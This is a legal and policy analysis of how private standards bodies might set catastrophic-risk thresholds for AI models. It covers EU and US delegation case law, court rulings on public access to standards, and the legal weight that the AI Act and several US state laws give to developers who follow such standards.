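| Assessment | Compare the finished text with the law and the request | Little to compare if both say only "acceptable" |
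| Citation | Publish the reference or refuse | Can deny the standard legal effect, but cannot write in a different level |
| Formal objection | If Parliament or a member state objects, keep, restrict or withdraw the reference | Can remove the legal effect after companies have begun to rely on it |

Goodman notes that the Commission frequently uses its power to refuse to cite standards, usually on the advice of outside consultants. For AI standards, it has chosen to use its own staff instead, and they did a trial review of the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can also write common specifications itself if a standard proves inadequate, although it told the European Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

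According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, its reviewers check that a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, that its tests are reproducible and produce objectively verifiable results, and that it avoids interpreting legal requirements. These demands are sensible for a method of measuring sulphur, but they conflict when the law requires only that risk be "acceptable". The reviewers could object to a standard that lets each developer decide what is acceptable, because it leaves room for arbitrary choices, or to one that sets a figure, because it interprets the law.

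The Commission's position that it may not interfere with technical content protects engineers from political interference in decisions such as how thick a cable should be. It becomes a problem if "technical content" includes deciding how much danger the public should bear.

### A tolerable level of risk under Meroni

Suppose an EU law required developers to keep the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks "acceptable", and a cited standard defined "acceptable" as a score of no more than 60%. The committee that wrote the standard would have chosen between safety and the benefits of more capable models, which is a policy decision rather than an executive one. The law would give a judge no criterion for deciding that 60% was right and 70% wrong. As a private body, the committee could not rely on the greater freedom that the 2014 ruling gave to EU agencies. The delegation would therefore be unlawful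 on a straightforward reading of *Meroni*.

The facts of *Meroni* count against the defence that the Commission takes the final decision when it cites the standard. The High Authority also took the final decision, issuing the payment orders in its own name. But the court annulled the orders, in part because the High Authority had adopted the agencies' figures without adequate reasons. The Commission would be in a similar position if it cited the 60% figure without explaining why it accepted that much risk.

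If the Commission published its own explanation, it would be choosing the level itself, which is hard to reconcile with its view that it may not interfere with technical content. The EU treaties also reserve the essential elements of a policy for legislation. Parliament and the member states could argue that the tolerable chance of mass death is such an element, and that even the Commission may not decide it without their instructions.

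The duty to give reasons is also relevant. The Commission says that committee minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law, and that it must refuse access to them to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. If the reasons for the 60% figure appeared only in those papers, an affected company or citizen would be in a similar position to the Meroni firms in 1956, which were given a figure without an explanation of how it was reached.

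A law that itself stated the tolerable risk would have a fair chance of satisfying *Meroni*. If legislators set a limit such as a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, the committee would have the defined task of finding the matching test score. A court could check whether the committee's evidence supported its answer, whether it had ignored contrary evidence and whether it had followed any instruction about what to do when experts disagreed. The judges could not verify the estimate and would probably leave the committee some room for technical judgment.

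The EU could instead let a public agency set the threshold, under conditions like those placed on ESMA. This would be less open to legal challenge than having CEN set it, but Parliament and the member states would still have to write the criteria. ESMA's powers were temporary and meant for emergencies, while a risk threshold might last for years.

Some proposals would keep moral choices away from committees. *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation* (Micklitz, 2023), a report for two European consumer organisations, assumes that there is no workable alternative to technical standards for AI. One option it sets out is to amend the EU's standardisation regulation to include "red lines" for matters that standards should not settle. Goodman doubts that the standards bodies would answer hard questions of value in any case, and suggests developing common practices in regulatory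 sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox could help a regulator compare safeguards against biological misuse before release, but not decide how much remaining danger to accept.

### Private rule-makers in American courts

American judges share a similar worry but put more weight on who makes the final decision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set maximum hours for the whole industry and minimum wages for their districts. Mine owners could formally refuse the rules, but those who did faced a prohibitive tax and could not sell coal to the federal government. The Court therefore treated the rules as "in fact, compulsory", rejecting the argument from voluntariness 80 years before *James Elliott*.

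The Court called this delegation in its "most obnoxious form", because the power went to private persons whose interests were often opposed to those of others in the same business. *A modest revision of accepted wisdom* (2017), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, draws attention to this concern about laws that favour one class over another. The concern applies readily to an AI committee on which large developers could set safety requirements for smaller rivals. It is less clear that it extends to the public, since the people who might die in a pandemic are not competitors, although their interests can be just as opposed to those of a company that wants a lenient threshold.

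Four years later, the Court approved a revised coal scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*. Private parties could recommend rules, but a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

The Amtrak case, *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), concerned a body that was hard to classify as public or private. In 2008 Congress had told Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to write performance standards for passenger trains jointly with a federal agency. Freight companies own most of the track that Amtrak uses, and a regulator could investigate if a train was on time less than 80% of the time for two quarters in a row. Congress had set the 80% threshold, but the joint standards would define "on time". That definition would determine whether a train ten minutes late counted as on time, so the freight companies had good reason to care who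 wrote it.

An appeals court had struck down the scheme because it regarded Amtrak as a private company. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose because the government owned most of its stock, chose most of its board and set its goals. In 2016 the appeals court struck the scheme down again, this time because it gave a self-interested company regulatory power over its competitors. Under these rulings, a threshold from NIST would not raise the problem of private delegation, since NIST is a federal agency, and NIST has no AI models to sell. But a public body's threshold could still be open to challenge if the body had a commercial stake in it.

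The most recent ruling, the US Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a contribution rate that a private non-profit company helps to calculate every quarter. American telecoms carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The company estimates the fund's expenses and adds up the carriers' expected revenue. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of expected revenue that each carrier must pay, which was 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022.

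The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates. The company therefore makes recommendations and the FCC has the final authority, as in *Sunshine Anthracite*. Yet the figure counts as approved if the FCC makes no change within 14 days. Silent approval would be a weak safeguard for a risk threshold, because an agency without its own testing staff might have the legal right to change a 60% pass mark but no basis for choosing another figure.

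The law on private delegation is not entirely settled. According to the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that she doubted the Constitution contains a distinct rule against it.

The majority also rejected the argument that Congress had to put a numerical cap on the charges. It held that the statute gave the FCC enough guidance by telling it to collect "sufficient" funds and describing which services and customers to support. A legislature might therefore satisfy American law without stating a tolerable probability of catastrophe. But the FCC could work out what was "sufficient" by adding up the cost of the services. An agency told to keep risk "acceptable" would have no comparable calculation to make unless the statute also explained which harms count and how to weigh them against the benefits.

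None of the judges in these cases decided whether the number itself was a good one. The court in *Meroni* annulled the orders without finding that the levy was too high, and the Supreme Court upheld the American scheme without finding that 25.2% was fair. A ruling can establish that the right body made a decision within its powers and, in some systems, gave adequate reasons. A court could therefore uphold a reckless threshold, such as a 60% pass mark, or void a cautious and well-supported one because the wrong committee chose it.

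The wording of an agency's rule can determine whether the agency or the standards body sets the legal threshold. Suppose a US agency examines a private standard and adopts its 2027 edition, which has a pass mark of 60%. If the standards committee raises the mark to 70% in 2029, the legal threshold stays at 60% until the agency changes its rule. If the rule refers instead to "the current edition", the committee can change the legal threshold by itself, and the arrangement begins to resemble the one in *Carter Coal*.

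## Court rulings on public access to standards

Anyone who wants to check how much risk a committee accepted usually has to buy its standard. One standard for each of the ten subjects in the Commission's AI request would cost about €1,500 in total, based on the price of the German edition of EN 18286. An AI developer could easily afford that, but a local journalist or a small charity might well give up, particularly because buyers cannot tell beforehand whether the text contains the risk threshold they are looking for.

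CEN and CENELEC leave the sale of their standards to their national members. The experts who draft the text mostly work at their employers' expense, so sales revenue covers other costs, such as committee staff, editing, translation and later revisions. *Is it really all about the money?*, a commentary on the leading EU case, explains that the standards organisations hold the copyright and rely on sales to finance their work. Without copyright, the first buyer could post the text online for everyone else. CEN and CENELEC therefore have experts sign over the rights to exploit their contributions, according to the European Commission. Most court cases about access to standards are essentially disputes about this income.

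### Public.Resource.Org and the toy standards

In 2018 two non-profits, Right to Know from Ireland and Public.Resource.Org, an American group that puts legal texts online, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Buying the four would have cost nearly €1,200, according to CircleID's *A Landmark Standards Human Rights Judgment* (2024). Three covered chemicals in toys, including chemistry sets. The fourth described how to simulate wear on coated metal objects before testing whether they release nickel, which causes skin allergies.

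The organisations relied on Regulation 1049/2001, the EU law on access to its institutions' documents. An institution must refuse a request if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that the Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright and because it saw no such public interest. The Commission confirmed its refusal in January 2019, and the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld it in July 2021, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

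On appeal, the organisations argued that harmonised standards could not be protected by copyright, and that even if they could, the public's interest in reading them came first. Advocate General Laila Medina accepted the first, more radical argument in June 2023. She reasoned that cited standards were part of EU law after *James Elliott*, and that the Commission started and controlled the work on them. In her view, the rule of law requires free access to the law, so nobody should be able to use copyright to charge for it.

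The Grand Chamber, the large panel that hears the Court of Justice's most important cases, ruled for the organisations on 5 March 2024, but on the narrower argument. It reasoned first that a cited standard has legal effects, including the presumption of conformity. The nickel standard had an even stronger effect, because the EU's chemicals law required testers to use CEN's methods. People must be able to find out what the law requires of them, and those the law protects must be able to check that others obey it. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure and annulled the Commission's refusal.

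The Court's reasoning about protected people matters most for catastrophic risk. Under that reasoning, a person who could die in a pandemic also has a claim to read the biological-weapons threshold. If the Court had considered only companies' need to know their duties, it might have been enough that developers could buy the standard.

The nickel case also involved a division of labour like the one that would suit an AI threshold. EU legislators set the limit, at 0.5 micrograms per square centimetre per week for most objects that touch the skin, and left the test method to CEN. The Court still required disclosure of the method. That was sensible, because a test that simulated less wear would let more objects pass under the same legal limit.

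### What a reader may do with the copy

The Court accepted the public-interest argument and did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright. In *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), issued on the day of the ruling, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC welcomed the fact that the judges had not followed the Advocate General on copyright. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reported that lawyers for the two organisations predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", because national bodies could no longer sell standards that the Commission had to provide for free.

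The lawyers' prediction looks overstated so far, partly because the ruling concerns requests to the Commission and does not oblige anyone to post standards online. Anyone can request a cited standard in writing without giving a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take 15 more in exceptional cases. A dissatisfied applicant can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the General Court or complain to the Ombudsman. EN 18286 should have been open to such requests since the Commission cited it in October 2026.

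An applicant who receives the text can read it but may not be free to share it, because the access law leaves copyright limits on copying in place, as CEN and CENELEC pointed out to Euronews. A charity that posted EN 18286 on its website could therefore be sued. A newspaper could safely report that the pass mark in a future standard was 60%, because copyright protects wording, not facts, but readers who wanted to check the test conditions would each have to apply for a copy.

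### The action by ISO and IEC

Many European standards reproduce an ISO or IEC text, so a request to the Commission for access can also lead to the release of an international standard. On 27 September 2024 the Commission decided to release some of these standards, and in December ISO and IEC asked the General Court to annul the decision. The EU General Court's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025) sets out their case, T-631/24.

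ISO and IEC argue that the March ruling covered only harmonised standards and that the Commission never considered whether the public interest extends to international ones. They also say the Commission failed to consult them, took their property without compensation and put the EU's international relations at risk. They base the last argument on a World Trade Organization agreement that relies on ISO and IEC standards to reduce trade barriers and gives the two bodies administrative tasks. They say governments do not expect them to do that work for free.

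No ruling in the case appears to have been published by early December 2026. In April 2026, in a dispute over cigarette tests, the Court of Justice held that people affected by an EU law must have free access to the ISO standards built into it (Clarke-Williams, 2026, *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*). That decision has probably made the argument about scope harder to win. CEN and CENELEC (2026) stress that the judges again did not address whether copyright exists in the standards.

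ISO and IEC also object that the Commission gives their texts to anyone in the world, including people EU law does not apply to. This objection has some force for a standard on toys sold in Europe, but much less for a threshold on engineered pandemics, because those could kill people anywhere.

### Drafts, minutes and names

The 2024 ruling gives the public a right to read a standard once the choices in it are final. Anyone who wants to influence a risk level, or find out why the committee chose it, needs the committee's earlier documents. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk and quality management, and for the experts' affiliations. The Commission refused more than three months later.

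In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission defended such refusals by citing legal status and commercial interests. It concluded that, under the 2024 ruling, there "cannot be an overriding public interest" in releasing uncited drafts and committee papers, because they have no legal effect.

It is right about when legal effects begin, but its conclusion does not follow. The Court held that being part of EU law was enough to create an overriding public interest. It did not hold that this was the only way to create one. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, likewise points out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

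An older ruling also poses some difficulty for the Commission. In *ClientEarth v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to release studies for possible environmental laws, reasoning that citizens should be able to scrutinise such material in time to influence the outcome. The Commission could answer that a standard is not legislation, and that experts negotiate more frankly in private. These arguments are reasonable when a committee is settling a technical detail such as cable thickness, but much weaker when it is making a choice that would otherwise belong to a parliament.

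The commercial argument is also stronger for some documents than for others. A nearly final draft can replace the finished standard, so giving it away could reduce sales, although the standards bodies already open drafts to comment during the public enquiry. A company that read the minutes would still have to buy the standard. Releasing a list of the experts' employers seems unlikely to cost CEN any income.

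Privacy is a better reason for withholding names. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission had earlier cited both privacy and copyright when it explained to the complainant why the minutes were not public. But CEN could protect individuals and still publish how many experts work for AI developers, consultancies, universities and charities.

The Commission gave a different answer about experts' affiliations, saying that it held no such documents. The access law covers only documents an institution holds, so the Commission cannot hand over a list it has never had, though it could ask for one. Some officials can open JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform, but the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The same answer would be weaker for drafts, because CEN reports that the Commission has permanent access to them.

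The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but suggested ways for the Commission to press for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Unless the Commission acts on those suggestions or a court disagrees with the Ombudsman, citizens will be able to read a risk level but not the arguments behind it. For example, if most experts on a committee wanted a 45% pass mark but two large developers held out for 60%, the published standard would contain only the 60% figure.

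### American cases on copying

American courts have mostly dealt with a different dispute, about whether someone who already has a standard may copy it for others.

Peter Veeck bought a model building code from the private body that wrote it and posted it on his website about north Texas as the law of Anna and Savoy, two small towns that had adopted it. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled for Veeck, holding that once the towns enacted the code, its text was their law and anyone could copy it. The private body kept its copyright in the code as a model code. The judges distinguished this from a law that only refers to an outside standard. Under this reasoning, anyone would be able to copy a committee's test and pass mark if an AI statute reproduced them, but might not be able to if the statute only told developers to follow "the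 current ISO standard".

In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered Georgia's claim to copyright in the notes printed with its official legal code. The Court held, by five votes to four, that legislators cannot be the authors, for copyright purposes, of what they produce in their official work. The ruling depends on who wrote the text, so it offers little direct guidance on standards written by private committees. NIST's publications raise no such problem, because federal law already denies copyright to works by federal employees.

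The most useful American case for AI standards is *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023). Three private bodies sued Public.Resource.Org for posting hundreds of their standards that government rules had incorporated by reference, that is, named instead of printed. The federal appeals court in Washington held that non-commercial posting of incorporated standards was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court did not decide whether the standards had lost copyright altogether, much as the Court of Justice left the question open six months later.

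UpCodes, a company that sells software for finding and using building codes, has tested whether a business may do the same. In October 2024, a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to order UpCodes to take down standards belonging to the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), finding that this was probably fair use even though the company makes money. ASTM appealed the decision.

Standards bodies have meanwhile asked Congress to protect their copyrights. Under the Pro Codes bill, a standard would keep its copyright after incorporation into law if its owner made it free to read online. The bill won a majority in the House of Representatives in July 2024 but fell short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Critics object that readers might be unable to download, print or search the text. These limits would hinder researchers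 comparing successive editions of a threshold, though free reading access would still be better than a paywall.

Americans can thus often share a standard, at some legal risk, while Europeans can demand a copy from the Commission but may not be allowed to share it. For a risk threshold, the American result seems more useful, because public criticism depends on many people reading the same text. But somebody has to be willing to post the standard and defend a lawsuit, which took Public.Resource.Org ten years in the case of the ASTM standards.

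### Who would pay instead

A serious argument for paywalls is that drafting and maintaining a standard costs money, and if readers do not pay, somebody else must. IBF Solutions, a company that advises manufacturers on product safety, warns that national bodies would lose income if access were free and that the loss would affect the technical committees. It also sees a possible split between European and international standards, because ISO and IEC might stop letting Europe adopt standards that it would then have to publish for free. A split would weaken the best argument for letting standards bodies set thresholds, which is that their work reaches across borders.

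But there is little evidence that free access destroys sales. In the ASTM case, the appeals court noted that Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for 15 years and that the plaintiffs still had no economic analysis showing harm. ASTM's sales had grown over that time. One likely reason is that laws often cite old editions, while professionals want the newest. This may not apply in Europe, where the Commission cites current editions, so a free copy would compete directly with the one on sale.

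The funding argument for charging for standards barely applies to catastrophic risk. A quality management standard can sell to every company that provides a high-risk AI system, but only the developers of the most powerful models would want a standard on mass-casualty capabilities. If 30 companies each bought five copies at €150, the total income would be €22,500, which would cover little of the cost of three years of committee work. Charging for such a text would keep the public from reading it for little income. A general rule on free access would threaten far more income because it would also cover thousands of other standards.

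Replacing the income from selling standards changes who has influence over them. ETSI, the third official European standards body, which covers telecommunications, gives all its standards away and relies heavily on membership fees. Its members include large technology companies, which vote directly on much of its work. Members with larger turnover pay higher fees and have more voting weight, so a consumer group would have less voting power than a big manufacturer. If CEN funded free AI standards in this way, the public would gain the right to read a threshold, but the companies subject to it would gain more control over its content.

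Public funding avoids that problem but gives governments power over the body's budget. When the body is deciding how many deaths to risk, some dependence on elected politicians is arguably an advantage, provided they cannot use the budget to dictate test results. The EU could settle the question in the new standardisation regulation that the Commission has proposed. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) discusses the proposal from the software industry's perspective.

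### Publishing a threshold for dangerous capabilities

Few people would want to publish every detail of the biological-weapons test. Besides the dangers already mentioned, developers who wanted a low score could train a model to fail the published questions.

EU institutions must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine public security. Unlike the exception for commercial interests, this one has no override for the public interest. But the Court of Justice held in 2009 that a deliberately unpublished annex listing articles banned from aircraft cabins could not impose obligations on individuals. The case arose after Gottfried Heinrich had to leave a plane in Vienna in 2005 because of tennis rackets in his cabin baggage.

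A secret set of questions is easier to defend than a secret list of banned articles. Students accept exams without seeing the paper in advance because they know the syllabus and the pass mark. A standard could likewise publish the 60% level, the subjects covered, the number of questions, the marking rules, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use, along with harmless sample questions. Researchers did something similar in 2024 with WMDP, a public benchmark of more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive material. However, a high score on such substitute questions is less convincing evidence of real danger.

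A committee as large as JTC 21 could hardly keep the questions secret. A government laboratory would have to write and hold them, and the standard would describe how to use them.

The laboratory would then take over the test-writer's partial control of the threshold. If the laboratory switched to easier questions, a model's score might rise from 58% to 63%. It could reduce this problem by running older models on both sets of questions and publishing their scores. If the older models also gained about five points, the new questions would be easier, and the regulator would have to adjust the pass mark or reject the new set.

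## What the law gives a developer who follows a standard

Suppose a standard sets a maximum score of 60% on a biological-weapons test, and a developer's model scores 58%. The legal benefit of passing depends on the statute that refers to the standard. One statute might require regulators to presume that the developer obeyed the law, while another might only require the developer to discuss the standard on its website. The statute's wording therefore shows how much power the standards committee holds, but not how careful its standard is, because a legislature can also protect developers who follow a careless one.

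| Rule | What following the standard does | Where it appears | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | Authorities must treat the product as lawful unless they prove otherwise | EU AI Act | In force, but no such standard exists for general-purpose models |
| Affirmative defence | A developer that proves it followed the standard, and met any other conditions, escapes liability | Colorado's 2024 AI law; Texas's AI law | Colorado repealed; Texas in force |
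| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The accuser must prove that the developer was careless | Colorado's 2024 AI law | Repealed |
| Evidence of care | A court weighs the standard along with everything else | American negligence law | In force |
| Duty to explain | The developer must publish how it approaches standards | California, New York, Illinois | California in force; the others start in 2027 and 2028 |

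The table runs from most to least legal weight, but the order is rough. Regulators can overcome a presumption of conformity with good evidence, whereas a developer that proves an affirmative defence wins even if it broke the law.

### The European presumption

Article 40 of the EU AI Act offers the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but only to the extent that a cited standard covers the duty in question. A standard on testing for biological misuse, for example, would create no presumption that the developer had protected its model against theft. A developer that follows a standard is also still bound by the duty itself.

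Some EU product laws also let manufacturers assess their own products, without an outside inspection, if they have applied harmonised standards. For products containing high-risk AI systems, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems.

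Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the duties most relevant to catastrophe, such as testing a model and reducing large-scale risks. It applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it has met these duties "until a harmonised standard is published". After that, a provider that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity. A provider that uses neither must persuade the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

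A standard that replaced the code would carry more legal weight, because only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standardisation. The developers that signed the code would also no longer set the criteria for acceptable risk. If the standard contained the 60% figure, a committee's choice would have the strongest legal backing that the Act gives to any private text.

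The word "published" in Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act could leave developers with a gap. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 on 30 July 2026, but the Commission did not cite it until 76 days later. If developers could rely on the code of practice only until a standard was published, and the presumption of conformity began only on citation, they would have neither during a gap like this. It would make more sense for the code to count until citation. Recital 117 gives this reading some support, since it makes the presumption depend on the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, first finding the standard suitable.

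Nobody is likely to test this soon. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission wanted to try out the code before starting work on standards for general-purpose models, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. Article 40 allows the Commission to wait, because it requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems but, for general-purpose models, only "as applicable". The 2026 amendments did not change Article 55.

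### Who can rebut it, and what victims can claim

For general-purpose models, only the Commission can rebut the presumption, because it alone enforces those rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose them since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ* on general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but the AI Office now supervises many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

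The Commission could most easily argue that the developer did not follow the standard, or that the standard does not cover the duty at issue. It could also argue that a model that meets the standard still falls short of the law, but this would be awkward because the Commission would have approved the standard when it cited it.

The presumption doesn't determine whether a developer owes anyone compensation. *James Elliott* established this for contract claims. For deaths and injuries, the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

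Under that directive, courts presume a product was defective if its manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule, but they don't presume it was safe if the manufacturer obeyed the rule. A manufacturer can escape liability if a legal requirement caused the defect, but that defence would rarely help a company that followed a voluntary standard. EU law therefore gives a developer who follows a standard strong protection against regulators but much less against victims' claims.

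### Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 AI law concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It referred to ISO/IEC 42001 and to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. If the state's attorney general sued a company under the law, the court had to presume that the company had used reasonable care if it had met the law's specific duties. Companies that used AI in such decisions could show this care by having a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

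The law also gave a company an affirmative defence if it found and cured its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. The company also had to otherwise comply with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a recognised framework at least as strict. The attorney general could approve other frameworks. Both the defence and the presumption applied only to the attorney general's cases, so neither would have stopped an injured person from suing under other laws.

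No court ever interpreted these clauses, because Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), but the governor signed its replacement on 14 May. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

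Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme and the affirmative defences. It makes sense that they were dropped together, since protection from liability is a useful incentive only if developers could otherwise be held liable.

Texas's AI law has applied since 1 January 2026. DLA Piper (2025) lists compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to its framework, among the law's safe harbours, rules that protect a company from some or all liability if it followed a named standard or framework. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) describes a narrower protection. Under section 552.105(e)(2)(D), a defendant is not liable if it discovers a violation through "an internal review process" and substantially complies with NIST's profile or another recognised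 framework. This clause would not protect a company that followed the profile perfectly but learned of its violation from the attorney general.

Section 552.105(c) presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they followed a standard. This seems to add little, since none of the duties in the chapter mentions reasonable care. Most of them forbid intentional acts, such as developing AI to incite people to commit crimes. Penalties are up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

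Texas's law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, and Colorado's referred to the latest version of the framework, so a revision by NIST could change who qualifies for protection.

Ohio has a stronger safe harbour for data breaches. Since 2018, a company sued over a breach has had an affirmative defence to negligence and similar claims if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO/IEC 27000 series. Unlike the defences in Colorado and Texas, Ohio's applies to private lawsuits. If a legislature copied it for AI, victims' ability to recover damages for negligence would depend on what a standards body had written.

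### The state laws on catastrophic risk

The three state laws that do address catastrophic risk give standards the least weight, and none of them offers a developer any protection for following one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". California's SB 53 has the same clause. New York's RAISE Act uses California's language, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

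SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The RAISE Act and most of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois developers have until 2028 to publish their frameworks and begin annual audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

The Illinois law covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Legislators set those figures but left developers to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. One developer could set its threshold at 45% on the biological-weapons test and another at 70%, and both could comply.

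Standards may still gain legal force indirectly, because a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. A developer that wrote the 60% limit into its framework and then released a model that scored 65% without the promised safeguards would break the law, even though no legislator chose 60%. A developer that promised only to "consider relevant standards" would run much less risk of a violation, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague.

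The Illinois audit does little to remove that incentive. An independent auditor must report each year on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework duties, but those duties do not require strict thresholds. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report, so outsiders may at least learn that a threshold is vague.

### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

If no statute settles the matter, American courts ask whether a company took reasonable care. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

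A federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but he did not treat it as the test, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt new devices. He wrote that courts ultimately decide what care is required, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

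American courts generally treat compliance with a safety standard as evidence that a company was careful, and failure to comply as evidence that it was not, but neither is conclusive. Medicine is a partial exception, because courts have traditionally let doctors' customary practice define what care requires. AI developers could ask for the same deference, arguing that jurors cannot judge a virology test. But a doctor mainly puts the patient at risk, usually with the patient's consent, while a developer can put people at risk who have never used its product.

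### One disaster under each rule

Suppose the developer whose model scored 58% releases it with every safeguard the standard requires. A year later, a small group uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 400 people. Investigators discover that the company ran its own trial before release and found that the model could guide novices through laboratory steps the official test did not cover. An extra filter costing $1 million would probably have blocked this help.

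If the EU had cited the standard, the Commission would have to presume that the developer had met the duties the standard covered. The trial would help to rebut that presumption, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks, and this developer knew of a risk that it had left in place. Victims' families claiming compensation would not have to rebut the presumption. They would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect contributed to the deaths, which could be difficult if the attackers also used textbooks. Under the new directive, the attackers' crime would not reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the model also contributed to the deaths.

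Under an affirmative defence like Ohio's, the developer would defeat the families' negligence claims, despite the trial, by proving that it had followed the standard. Texas's defence would make no difference, because the families could not sue under that law and the developer would not have violated it unless it intended to incite a crime. A separate clause in the Texas law protects a defendant when another person uses its system in a forbidden way.

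Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the families would have to show that the developer was careless. Texas's product liability law offers a model. A manufacturer that met a mandatory federal safety standard is presumed not liable, but a claimant can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. Under such a rule, a jury could find that the committee's choice of 60% was too lenient.

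The company's own trial would be the families' best evidence. Without it, they might well lose, so this rule could punish a developer for doing more than the official test. The Texas AI law and Colorado's repealed one have the opposite effect, at least in cases brought by the attorney general, because they reward a company for finding its own violations.

Without a presumption, a jury could count the pass in the developer's favour and still decide that the developer should have installed the $1 million filter, just as the tug should have carried a radio. The families would first have to persuade the court that the developer owed them a duty of care and that the attackers' crime did not break the chain of causation, and they could lose on either point.

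A duty to explain would help the families least. Once the Illinois framework duties begin, the attorney general could penalise the developer for breaking its framework or misleading the public about its risks, but not for the deaths themselves. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty for a first violation as $1 million, which comes to $2,500 per death. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that individuals cannot sue under the California, New York or Illinois law, so the families would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability claims. The published framework could still help them in court by showing what the developer knew and promised.

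### Trading certification for protection

Some reformers want to offer developers more than this. An early version of SB 813, a California bill that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have given private certifiers influence over both the safety rules and victims' chances in court.

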